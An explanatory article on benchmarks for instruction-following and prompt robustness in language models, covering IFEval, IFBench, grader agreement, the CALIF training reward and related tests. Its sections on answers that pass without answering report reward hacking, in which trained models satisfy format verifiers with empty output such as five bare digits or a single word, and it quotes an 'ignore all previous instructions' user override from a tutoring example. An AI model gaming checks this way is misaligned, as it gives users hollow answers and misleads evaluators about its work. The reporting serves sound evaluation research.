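# Evaluating instruction-following and prompt robustness in language models

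## What is tested and how answers are graded

A language model is a system, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text in reply to a prompt, which is all the text it receives before it answers. Instruction-following is the model's ability to answer in the way the prompt requires, for example at the right length, in the right layout or in the assigned role. Prompt robustness is the ability to keep doing so when somebody words the same request differently. Researchers test both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a fixed procedure for grading the answers. Each requirement in a prompt is called a constraint, and much of the difficulty in testing is deciding whether an answer has met one.

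### What users and developers need

Users type requests and read the replies. Developers build products on top of a model, usually with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before anything the user types and often assigns the model a role. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public account of how the company wants its models to behave, notes that some developers pass the output straight to another program, which typically needs a precise format. Such a program may crash if it expects three fields and gets four, whereas a person who asked for three bullet points will hardly mind a fourth.

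Developers also need models to keep following their instructions when users try to override them. In one of the *Model Spec*'s examples, a developer tells the model to act as an algebra tutor that gives hints but not solutions, and the student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to keep giving hints, because a developer's instructions outrank a user's.

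OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, a product announcement from April 2025, lists six categories of instruction based on developer feedback: using a custom output format, avoiding certain things, following steps in a set order, including required content, sorting the output in a particular order, and admitting ignorance when the information isn't there. Among academic taxonomies, *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) has four categories (format, numeric, length and content), while *IF-RewardBench* (2026) has 7 broad ones and 54 narrow ones. *RubricEval* (2026) instead sorts whole instructions into those that combine several constraints, those with a logical structure, those that span several turns of conversation, and those in a system prompt.

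*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) makes the most useful distinction for grading. It separates hard constraints on surface form, such as a word count or a required keyword, from soft constraints on meaning and organisation, such as tone or method of reasoning. The boundary is a bit fuzzy. For example, the paper counts an answer's structure as soft, although a program can easily count bullet points.

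### An example prompt

Take a made-up prompt for a museum's app:

> You are a museum guide speaking to a group of ten-year-olds. Answer in exactly three bullet points. Give the cause before the effect. If you mention the Moon, end with a question. Why does the tide come in and go out?

The museum would normally put everything except the last sentence in its system prompt, and a visitor would type the question. Two of the four constraints are multi-step, meaning the model has to put things in sequence or check a condition before it acts.

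| Constraint | Kind | Who can check it | How the check can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak as a guide to ten-year-olds | Role | A person or another language model | Graders differ on what a ten-year-old understands |
| Exactly three bullet points | Format | A program that counts bullet marks | The model numbers its points, or nests one list in another |
| Cause before effect | Multi-step (order) | A person or another language model | The answer states the effect twice, once on each side of the cause |
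| End with a question if the answer mentions the Moon | Multi-step (condition) | Mostly a program: search for "Moon", look at the last character | The answer says "lunar", or puts an emoji after the question mark |

Even the easy rows require a decision about grading. Suppose the model writes three bullets about gravity and then asks, on a separate line, whether anyone has seen a rock pool at low tide. A program that counts bullet marks would pass this answer, but a strict reader could fail it for having a fourth part. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the rule of thumb that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a task, and that the task description should make clear anything the grader checks. So the museum has to decide this beforehand, and the sensible ruling is to allow the closing question on its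 own line.

The answer could also end with "Okay?", which would pass the program's check but not serve the museum's purpose, which was presumably to get the children talking. OpenAI asks its models to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, but the program checks only the letter.

### Once, or under every wording

Suppose a model meets all four constraints. The museum still knows little about how it will perform in use, because tomorrow a visitor will type "how come the sea goes away??" and a colleague will tidy the system prompt to read "Use three bullets, no more and no fewer". A perturbation is a change like these that leaves the correct answer or the requirement the same, and prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change under perturbations. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates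 the problem with two imaginary models that get the same perfect score on a benchmark, even though only one of them also copes with close variants of its prompts.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that many failures are hard or impossible to detect in single answers and come to light only when someone compares answers to related prompts. They write the ideal as an invariance:

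f(g(x)) = f(x)

Here x is a prompt, g is a change that shouldn't matter, and f is the model's output. For the museum, this is too strict if "equal" means the same words, since a different closing question is acceptable. The verdict should stay the same, so if the answer to one wording meets the constraints, the answer to the other should too. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) draw a similar boundary, accepting variation in summaries and creative writing but wanting invariance where a decision depends on the answer.

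How to combine results across different wordings of a prompt is a separate choice. If a model gets the museum prompt in five wordings, including the original, and passes on the original and three others, then by Faghih and colleagues' definitions it scores 100% on the original wording, 80% on the average over wordings, 100% on "at least one wording" and 0% on "all wordings". They call the difference between the last two scores the reliability gap. Dong and colleagues apply the all-wordings idea in reliable@k, the share of test cases in which a model passes all k related versions of a prompt.

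Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answer to the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next. Anthropic measures this variation separately with pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed. A model that succeeds 75% of the time has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. A tester who runs each wording only once therefore can't tell whether a failure came from the wording or from chance. Faghih and colleagues avoid this problem by using deterministic decoding, which removes the random choice of words, but many products don't use that setting.

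### Two pass rates

Now put five questions to the museum's guide. That makes five prompts with four constraints each, twenty constraints in all, and say the model breaks three of them. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of all individual constraints that the answers meet, here 17 out of 20, or 85%. The task-level pass rate is the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint, and it depends on where the failures fall. If all three are in one answer, four prompts out of five are clean and the rate is 80%. If they are in three different answers, it is 40%. (Some papers say "prompt-level" for task-level, following IFEval, a widely used set of format constraints that a program can check.)

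The task-level rate also falls as prompts include more constraints. If a model meets each constraint with probability 0.9, and the failures are independent, it meets all four constraints in a prompt with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and all ten with probability about 35%. Failures are often not independent, because constraints can conflict. For example, a chatty guide persona can make a model more likely to exceed a three-bullet limit. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) tests for this kind of conflict by putting identical format constraints into paired prompts, one with a persona and one without.

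A developer whose software breaks on any error needs the task-level rate, while the constraint-level rate is more useful for finding out what to fix. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, reasoning that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is still better than one that fails immediately. However, partial credit also rewards a model for some constraints it meets by default. If a visitor asks why volcanoes erupt, the answer probably won't mention the Moon, so the model meets the fourth constraint without having to do anything.

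### Three kinds of grader

A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer meets a constraint. It runs quickly, uses little compute and always returns the same result for the same answer, but it can reject a good answer that doesn't match the expected pattern. Anthropic describes a grader that penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

Human graders can check all four of the museum's constraints, and researchers usually treat their verdicts as the standard for the other graders. But human grading is slow and expensive, and Anthropic's developer documentation recommends avoiding it where possible.

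The third kind is the judge model, a language model that grades or compares answers. It can check soft constraints on far more answers than people can. Testers often give it a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each checked separately. For the museum prompt, the criteria might be whether a ten-year-old would know every word, whether the answer addresses visitors as a guide would, and whether it covers the pull of gravity before the rise of the water. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a grading template that tells the judge to consider a single constraint apart from the general quality of the writing, reason step by step, and then give a score. The score is 0 or 1 for an all-or-nothing constraint and can fall in between for one that can be partly met. Anthropic similarly suggests using a separate judge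 for each dimension and allowing it to answer "Unknown" so that it doesn't invent a verdict.

Judge models are also fallible. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists several biases, including a preference for long answers, a preference for models similar to the judge, and position bias, which is favouring an answer because of where it appears. The graders therefore need to be tested too, usually against human labels, a process called meta-evaluation. Anthropic's order of preference seems right: programs where possible, judge models where necessary, and people to check the judges. That last step still requires some human grading, whatever the documentation recommends.

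A grader can score one answer by itself, either as pass or fail or on a scale. It can also compare two answers and pick the better one, which is how people and judge models express preferences on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Or it can rank several answers, either directly or by adding up pairwise comparisons, though six answers make fifteen pairs. Comparing answers is often easier than scoring them, but it doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable, since one wins even if both break the instruction. Comparisons are also subject to position bias. The common remedy, which Silva and colleagues describe, is to have the judge compare the same pair twice with the order swapped.

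### Measuring agreement

Meta-evaluation needs a number for how well two graders agree, and the raw percentage flatters them. Two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader marks yes. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals the chance level, and negative when it is below that level.

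Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers and give the same verdict on 90. By chance, they would both pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. This low value is fair because the graders often disagree about which answers fail. They both pass 85 answers, both fail 5 and split on 10, so each grader fails 10 answers and the other fails only 5 of those.

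Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if one verdict is much more common than the other. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two examiners judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs made them fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but nearly all the verdicts were yes, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that yes and no were about equally common, but kept the agreement at 53 out of 60, kappa was 0.77. High agreement with low kappa is usually called the "kappa paradox" (*Measuring agreement among several raters*). It can affect evaluations of language models because good models meet most of their constraints, which makes "pass" the common verdict and lowers kappa. Comparing kappas from an easy benchmark and a hard one is therefore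 risky. Kowalska and colleagues also report agreement on each verdict separately, which for the left eyes was 94% for yes and 22% for no.

Rank correlation, most often Spearman's ρ, measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Because it ignores the size of the scores, it stays at 1 if a rewording lowers every model's score by twenty points. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in model outputs, therefore also reports the average difference in scores.

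### Prompts, perturbations, grader

Building a test of this kind requires choosing prompts, perturbations (possibly none) and a grader. These choices interact. If someone rewords "exactly three bullet points" as "a few bullet points", the requirement has changed, and a verifier that still requires three can wrongly fail the model. To prevent this, Faghih and colleagues had a judge model compare each paraphrase with the original question, ran a second automatic check that each implied the other, and then had people review about 1,250 pairs. Depending on the dataset, agreement that the two questions had exactly the same meaning ranged from 92% to 98%. Stricter checks didn't change their conclusions. Still, when a few rewordings in every hundred may differ slightly in meaning, a drop of two or three points under rewording is weak evidence against a model.

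## Format constraints checked by a program in IFEval and IFBench

The simplest test of instruction-following gives each prompt in a single wording and uses a program to check whether the response meets format constraints. The most popular is IFEval, which researchers at Google and Yale released in November 2023. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tests only constraints that a short program can check, to avoid the cost and inconsistency of human graders and the errors of judge models. It leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone", where the standard is unclear.

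### How IFEval works

IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups, including keywords, language, length, letter case and punctuation. Some are things people often want, such as a word limit, a reply in a particular language or output in JSON. Others, such as wrapping the entire answer in double quotation marks, are things users probably rarely want, and seem to be included mostly because they are easy to check.

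Zhou and colleagues built IFEval's 541 prompts in four steps. They appended one to three random constraints to each base prompt, such as "write an essay", used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, used it again to rephrase the remaining prompts, and then checked and edited every prompt by hand. They removed illogical combinations because random constraints can conflict, as when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. They rephrased the prompts because, if every prompt states a constraint in the same way, a good score may only mean that the model copes with that phrasing.

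The rephrasing varies the wording between prompts, but each prompt still appears in only one version. A later extension, IFEval++, addresses this gap.

Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests, includes a ready-to-run version of *IFEval*. In a typical prompt, the model must summarize the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. A good summary that contains one comma but meets the other two constraints counts as a failure in the task-level pass rate.

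### From a sentence to a verdict

Another IFEval prompt gives a paragraph about powering the US with renewable energy and asks for a summary in which words in all capital letters appear at least three times to highlight the key points. The dataset stores this prompt with a label for the type of constraint, "change_case:capital_word_frequency", and its settings, "at least" and 3. The label determines which program checks the model's answer, and the settings supply the program's parameters. The program counts the fully capitalised words in the answer and returns true if there are at least three, or false otherwise. It doesn't process the sentence in the prompt that states the constraint.

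As with the museum's closing question, the program checks only whether the text meets the literal constraint, not whether it serves the constraint's purpose. Because the paragraph is about the US, a model could reach the required number by mentioning "the US" three times without emphasising anything.

The verifier also doesn't check whether the response completes the task correctly. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words. The model's answer gives a name, a place and a year. It is well under the limit and would have passed even with the wrong name. Nearly any sensible answer to that question is short, so the word limit hardly tests anything.

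### Strict and loose scores

Verifiers can also fail good answers. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts that sentence in bold, which Markdown marks with two asterisks on either side, a program that compares the characters finds no match.

IFEval has two scores. The strict score is based on the answer as the model wrote it. The loose score also counts versions edited by removing the asterisks, deleting the first line (in case it is something like "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line (in case it is "Hope it helps."). Every combination of these three edits, together with the original, makes eight versions, and the constraint counts as met if any of them passes.

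Loose scoring is more likely to pass an answer that breaks the instruction. If the limit is 50 words and the model writes 58, with ten in the first line, deleting that line leaves 48 words and the answer passes, although the user received all 58. Zhou and colleagues therefore present the loose score as a complement to the strict one. People sometimes quote a single score without saying which it is, and the two can differ by five points.

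In the first IFEval results, GPT-4, tested in November 2023, had a strict task-level pass rate of 76.9%, while Google's PaLM 2 Small, tested that August, reached 43.1%. By mid-2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80%, according to Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest models have over a trillion. When a tiny model and a leading one both score in the eighties or nineties, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates them well.

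### IFBench and constraints that models haven't seen

Pyatkin and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), suspected that models were getting good at IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than at following constraints in general. They had some reason to, since the technical report for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B model describes making training data by combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list.

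Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraint types. They collected some from users of language models and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, then kept those that a Python program can check. Each of the 300 prompts combines an unreleased message from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, with one or two constraints. People checked that every pairing made sense, so that, for example, a constraint about code wasn't added to a request for a summary. Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 separate constraint types, called IFTrain, so that developers can train models without using the test's constraints.

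Many of the constraints are hard. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). In July 2025, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%.

*STAIF* (2026), a paper on a training method, includes results for the same models on both benchmarks, which makes the gap easy to see. The rates in this table are percentages.

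| Model and benchmark | Task-level, strict | Task-level, loose | Constraint-level, strict | Constraint-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on IFEval (Zhou and colleagues, 2023) | 76.9 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4.1 on IFEval (*STAIF*, 2026) | 87.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 on IFEval (*STAIF*, 2026) | 86.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4.1 on IFBench (*STAIF*, 2026) | 38.7 | 43.8 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
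| DeepSeek-V3.2 on IFBench (*STAIF*, 2026) | 39.7 | 43.5 | 42.3 | 46.8 |

Pyatkin and colleagues take the gap as a sign that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they learned its particular constraints but little that carries over to others. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because they deliberately picked challenging constraints for IFBench. Keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions is harder than leaving out commas, so a model that had never seen either benchmark would probably do worse on IFBench too.

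Their training experiments, which used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, are better evidence. In this method, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In one experiment, training and testing used the same constraint types but different ranges of numbers. For example, a model might be trained on "at most N sentences" with N between 20 and 40, then tested with N between 1 and 20. Models trained this way consistently did worse than models trained on the test's range, so even the skill of keeping to a sentence limit was partly tied to particular numbers. Training on a range wider than the test's worked as well as training on the same range, and often better.

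A wider variety of training constraints also improved performance on unseen ones. Training a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on the constraints from IFEval and IFTrain raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6, although the training included none of IFBench's constraints.

### Later scores, and removal from an index

Scores have since risen a lot. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026) published figures from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company that had included IFBench in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for overall ability. Two Grok models from xAI led with 82.9% and 81.3%, recent Gemini models scored 77% to 78%, and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. Three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of the overall index.

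Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis said in the same article that most tests in the index saturate within about six months and that IFBench had not. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index, giving saturation as the reason. The current version of the index, v5.0.1, combines nine other tests. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models as a standalone test, using 294 questions, five attempts per question and the loose task-level score.

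The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* leaderboard is 83.3%, for Grok 4.3 at its medium reasoning setting, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. *InfiX-V1* (November 2026) compares open-weight models, which anybody can download, and reports lower scores of 73.7% for InfiX-V1-preview, 73.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and 59.9% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

Good models were recently almost 30 points apart on the benchmark, so "saturated" is an odd word for it, although the top scores had bunched together and the test ranked models differently from the index. The test set has also been public for more than a year, which makes it harder to be sure that the constraints are new to a model. A more basic reason to be careful with the ranking is that a model can raise its score by giving worse answers.

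### Answers that pass without answering

Pyatkin and colleagues ran into this problem in their first paper. One of their training prompts posed a maths problem about finding a flower shop's most profitable price. It also required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, four particular keywords and the word "interview" at least five times. A model trained on verifier rewards repeatedly printed the required words in bold and ignored the maths problem.

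This is a case of reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. It also showed up in Tülu's average score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare answers to general requests. That score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after the training that had raised Tülu's IFBench score. Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. An answer that met at least some of its constraints got a bonus if the reward model also rated it highly, and a penalty if not. This brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped to 30, which erased most of the gain in following unseen constraints.

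*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether leading models do the same thing. The models received IFBench requests with and without the constraints. Verifiers measured constraint satisfaction using the loose task-level score, and three judge models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each answer dealt with the request, from 1 to 10.

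In the most striking example, DeepSeek V4 Pro received only the request and wrote a proper explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required the answer to include exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The verifier correctly passed this answer, but the judges rated it 2.00.

That example is extreme, but all the models that Yoon and colleagues compared in this way gave good answers to the bare requests and worse ones once the constraints were added. The biggest drops were among the models that met the most constraints. They also examined three pairs of checkpoints from OLMo 3, an open model family. In each pair, the version after reinforcement learning met more constraints and gave worse answers than the version before it. OLMo's training mixed instruction-following with other tasks, so this comparison can't show that the verifiers alone caused the decline.

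In a controlled experiment, Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning phase before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B. They used about 95,000 prompts, each with one to five constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. Averaged over the five configurations, training on verifier rewards raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100 but lowered response quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

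Some of the trained model's answers passed the format check without properly answering the prompt. One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The model wrote "!?!?" four times, each followed by one of the four words, and defined none of them. Another prompt asked the model to explain what a piece of code does without repeating any word more than five times, and the model answered only "config".

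After training, answers got worse by an average of 1.26 points even on prompts the original models had already passed. They got worse by 2.05 points on prompts the models had failed before training and passed afterward, which IFBench counts as improvements.

### What the verifier reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule, which relates a conditional probability to its reverse. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the response. A good response is one that is probable given both x and c, and Bayes' rule splits this probability up:

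p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The bottom term doesn't contain y, so it is the same for every response and doesn't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms of the rest turns the product into a sum, and the best response is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The left-hand term measures whether the response meets the constraints, and a verifier approximates it. The right-hand term is how probable the response would be if the user had sent only the request. "No. 0 1 2 3 4." scores perfectly on the left-hand term but very poorly on the right-hand one, because hardly anyone who asks for an explanation gets five digits. A reward that comes only from verifiers omits the right-hand term, so training can lower it to raise the left-hand term.

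The measurements are consistent with this account. Yoon and colleagues calculated the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that the original model assigns to each response given only the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, this average was −1.50 before training on verifier rewards and −5.91 after. The probability of a typical token thus fell from roughly 22% to 0.3%.

Adding the missing term to the reward fails in a new way, because repetitive text is very predictable and a model can raise its average probability by repeating itself. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 and quality fell to 1.91, below even the verifier-trained model.

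### CALIF

Their proposed correction, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards responses whose probability falls in the right range, rather than those with the highest possible probability. Before training, the original model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without. The average log-probability of each answer is then computed given the request without the constraints. This average is ℓ₀ for the answer written under the constraints and ℓ₁ for the other answer. Normally ℓ₀ is lower.

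During training, let v be the share of constraints that a new response meets and ℓ its average log-probability given the request. The reward r is

- r = v, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- r = v + 0.1, if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and v is above zero
- r = 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

If v is zero, the reward is zero. Under the lower bound, a response gets no bonus if it fits the request less well than the model's own earlier attempt. The upper bound removes the incentive to repeat, since a response more predictable than a free answer earns nothing.

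The training method compares eight responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so even a bonus of 0.1 can affect which ones are reinforced. A hollow response that meets its only constraint (scoring 1) still beats a thoughtful one that misses it (scoring 0). But when several responses meet the constraint, the bonus favours those that answer the request.

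Across the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and left quality at 4.59, about where it started. The results for Qwen3-1.7B show what each part of the reward does:

| Reward used to train Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
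| Verifier plus unbounded probability bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

CALIF improves constraint satisfaction by 7.66 points, less than half of the 17.95 points gained without it. Some of the difference came from answers like "config", which weren't real improvements. But the lower bound may also be too strict in some cases. The original models failed most IFBench prompts, so the answer that sets ℓ₀ will often have ignored its constraints. A genuine attempt to comply could easily look less natural than that answer and miss the bonus.

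A standard alternative is to penalise the model more heavily for drifting from its original behaviour. When Yoon and colleagues increased that penalty until quality returned to 3.98, constraint satisfaction was only 23.00, barely above the untrained model. So CALIF does better than simply training less. On three benchmarks graded with rubrics, CALIF also improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while verifier-only training did so in 14.

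The study's weak point is that all its quality ratings come from judge models, not people. A single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the training results. The grading criteria include depth and creativity, so a constraint that forces a short or plain answer can lower the rating even if the model has done everything right. Some of the drop is therefore due to the constraint rather than the model. The constraint can't explain the whole drop, because on the musical terms the CALIF-trained model used "!?!?" as instructed, defined each term, and got 6 out of 10, against 1 for the bare list. The researchers also had the judge compare CALIF's answers directly with those from verifier-only training, in both orders to cancel out position bias, though other biases of judge models remain. CALIF won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons, lost 222 and tied the rest.

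### LIFT-Bench grades the content too

CALIF changes the training reward and leaves IFBench unchanged. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces LIFT-Bench, a benchmark from AI21 Labs that grades the main task along with the constraints. The model writes a document on a given topic, usually from an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. A program or a judge model checks the constraint against that section only, so "write this section in French" is a different requirement from "include some French somewhere".

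The judge model checks whether each section covers the required content. In one example, the document is about the Ice Hockey World Championships, and the history section has to trace the tournament's origins and discuss its significance. The section also has to be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. These two requirements conflict slightly, because a German writer would normally use "Turnier". Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that the generating program doesn't check a task's constraints for conflicts.

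The benchmark has 784 tasks, with up to 80 constraints in one task. Following the outline accounts for 10% of the score and everything else for 90%. Goldstein and colleagues expect a score close to zero for a document that meets all the formatting constraints but has no real content. That depends on the mix of constraints, because the 90% also includes constraints on language, letter case and word counts, which such a document could still meet.

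The evaluation covered 17 models. On tasks with an outline, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96, Kimi K3 0.95 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano 0.59. Some "flat" tasks, included for comparison, have no outline and apply every constraint to the whole answer, as IFEval and IFBench do. These were harder for the strong models despite having far fewer constraints. GPT-5.5 fell to 0.71, no better than GPT-5 nano, while Kimi K3 led with 0.84. The cause is unclear, though conflicts between constraints may play a part, since they all apply to the same text.

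These averages are not directly comparable to the lower IFBench scores, because they count each constraint met, whereas the usual IFBench score requires a response to meet all of its constraints. If failures were independent, an average of 0.96 per constraint would mean that only about 44% of documents with 20 constraints met all of them.

Goldstein and colleagues varied the number of constraints in a section separately from the number in the other sections, so they could also measure distraction. Each step up in constraints on the other sections lowered GPT-5.5's score on a given section by about 1.5% and GPT-5 nano's by about 5.5%.

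LIFT, like IFBench, has a matching training set, so the two kinds of reward can be compared. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on each. Training on IFTrain raised the model's IFBench score from 27.0% to 43.0% but lowered its score on AdvancedIF, a benchmark with expert-written rubrics, from 39.2% to 37.4%. The typical answer also shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and to 18 with further training. With LIFT's training set, answers didn't shrink like this, and the AdvancedIF score rose slightly to 40.1%, but the IFBench score barely changed, at 27.8%. Grading the content therefore seems to prevent answers with little substance, at least in this model, without teaching it much about unfamiliar format constraints.

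Adding content also gives up some of what made IFEval attractive. The judge, Gemma-4-31b, agreed with human annotators at an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. At 0.73, the judge makes many mistakes, so small differences between models on the judged constraints call for some caution.

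### Inverse IFEval asks for the opposite of good habits

Another worry about IFEval is that its constraints mostly match how models already tend to write. Models use bullet points, headings and bold text without being told to. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when instructions go against these habits.

The team, based mainly at ByteDance and several Chinese universities, had worked on the example answers that companies use to train models. They noticed that annotators aim for correct facts, tidy formatting and well-commented code, so they listed these conventions and reversed them to create eight types of instruction. Examples include requests for advice with no lists or paragraph breaks, code without comments, text with deliberate flaws, and a wrong answer to an easy question. Experts wrote the first examples, language models generated more, and experts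 reviewed the results. The final set has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English.

A simple verifier can't check most of these constraints, so judge models grade the answers. The first judge matched human experts' verdicts 88% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then picked the most accurate judge for each type of instruction, adjusted the grading templates and added examples, which raised agreement to 98%. If they measured the 98% on the same answers they used to pick the judges, it somewhat overstates the judges' agreement with the experts.

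OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the English questions, at 75.7%, followed by o3-mini at 74.7% and GPT-5 at 73.7%. GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% and DeepSeek-V3.1 34.4%. Newer models have replaced all of these. Reasoning before answering seems to help, since the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% and the ordinary version 40.3%.

Scores differ widely between types of instruction, which the averages don't show. Claude 4 Opus, in its thinking mode, scored 90.3% when told to give wrong answers but 29.6% on faulty questions that it needed to correct. GPT-4.1 scored 30.8% and 51.9% on the same two types. The benchmark counts it as a failure when a model won't state a falsehood on request, though it's debatable whether the cause is a problem with following instructions or a strong preference for accuracy.

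Zhang and colleagues compare their questions to an IQ test, which measures something general through puzzles that nobody meets in daily life. They don't claim that anyone needs these particular answers. The comparison holds only if models that do well on reversed instructions also do well on the ordinary but unusual requests that their training missed, and a score on Inverse IFEval doesn't establish that by itself.

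## Roles and system prompts graded by rubric in AdvancedIF

System prompts often include requirements that no short program can check. Surge AI (2025), a company that supplies human-written data to AI developers, gives the example of a fitness coach named Jack. Jack's system prompt requires a bubbly, encouraging tone, at most two emojis per reply, no exclamation points and no Markdown. It also requires Jack to put the user's safety first and to use one fixed sentence whenever users want to compare their bodies with other people's. In the sample conversation, a user mentions a torn knee ligament, then asks for an exercise and meal plan to look "ripped" at a wedding in two months.

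A program can count emojis and exclamation points, but it can't check the tone, because encouragement has no fixed wording and a reply can include "you've got this" and still be discouraging. The fixed sentence is easy to match, but deciding when it applies requires understanding what the user wants. Whether the exercise plan is safe depends on an injury the user mentioned in the previous message.

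Surge, which sells human-written rubrics, exaggerates when it argues that the instructions people actually give hardly overlap with those a Python program can check. A program could check at least three of Jack's rules. But the rules it can't check matter, and training on verifier rewards may neglect them. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a paper about a company's self-hosted model, reports a sharp gain on strict constraints and a smaller one on loose constraints such as tone and role.

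### Writing a rubric

For the museum-guide prompt, a rubric that a judge model could check question by question might look like this:

1. Does the answer speak directly to a group of visitors, as a guide would?
2. Would a typical ten-year-old know every word, apart from words that the answer explains?
3. Does the answer have exactly three bullet points, not counting a closing question on its own line?
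4. Does the answer explain that gravity pulls on the sea before it says that the water rises or falls?
5. If the answer refers to the Moon by any name, does it end with a question that the children could discuss?

Question 3 includes the museum's ruling about the closing question, and question 5 rules out "lunar" and "Okay?" as loopholes.

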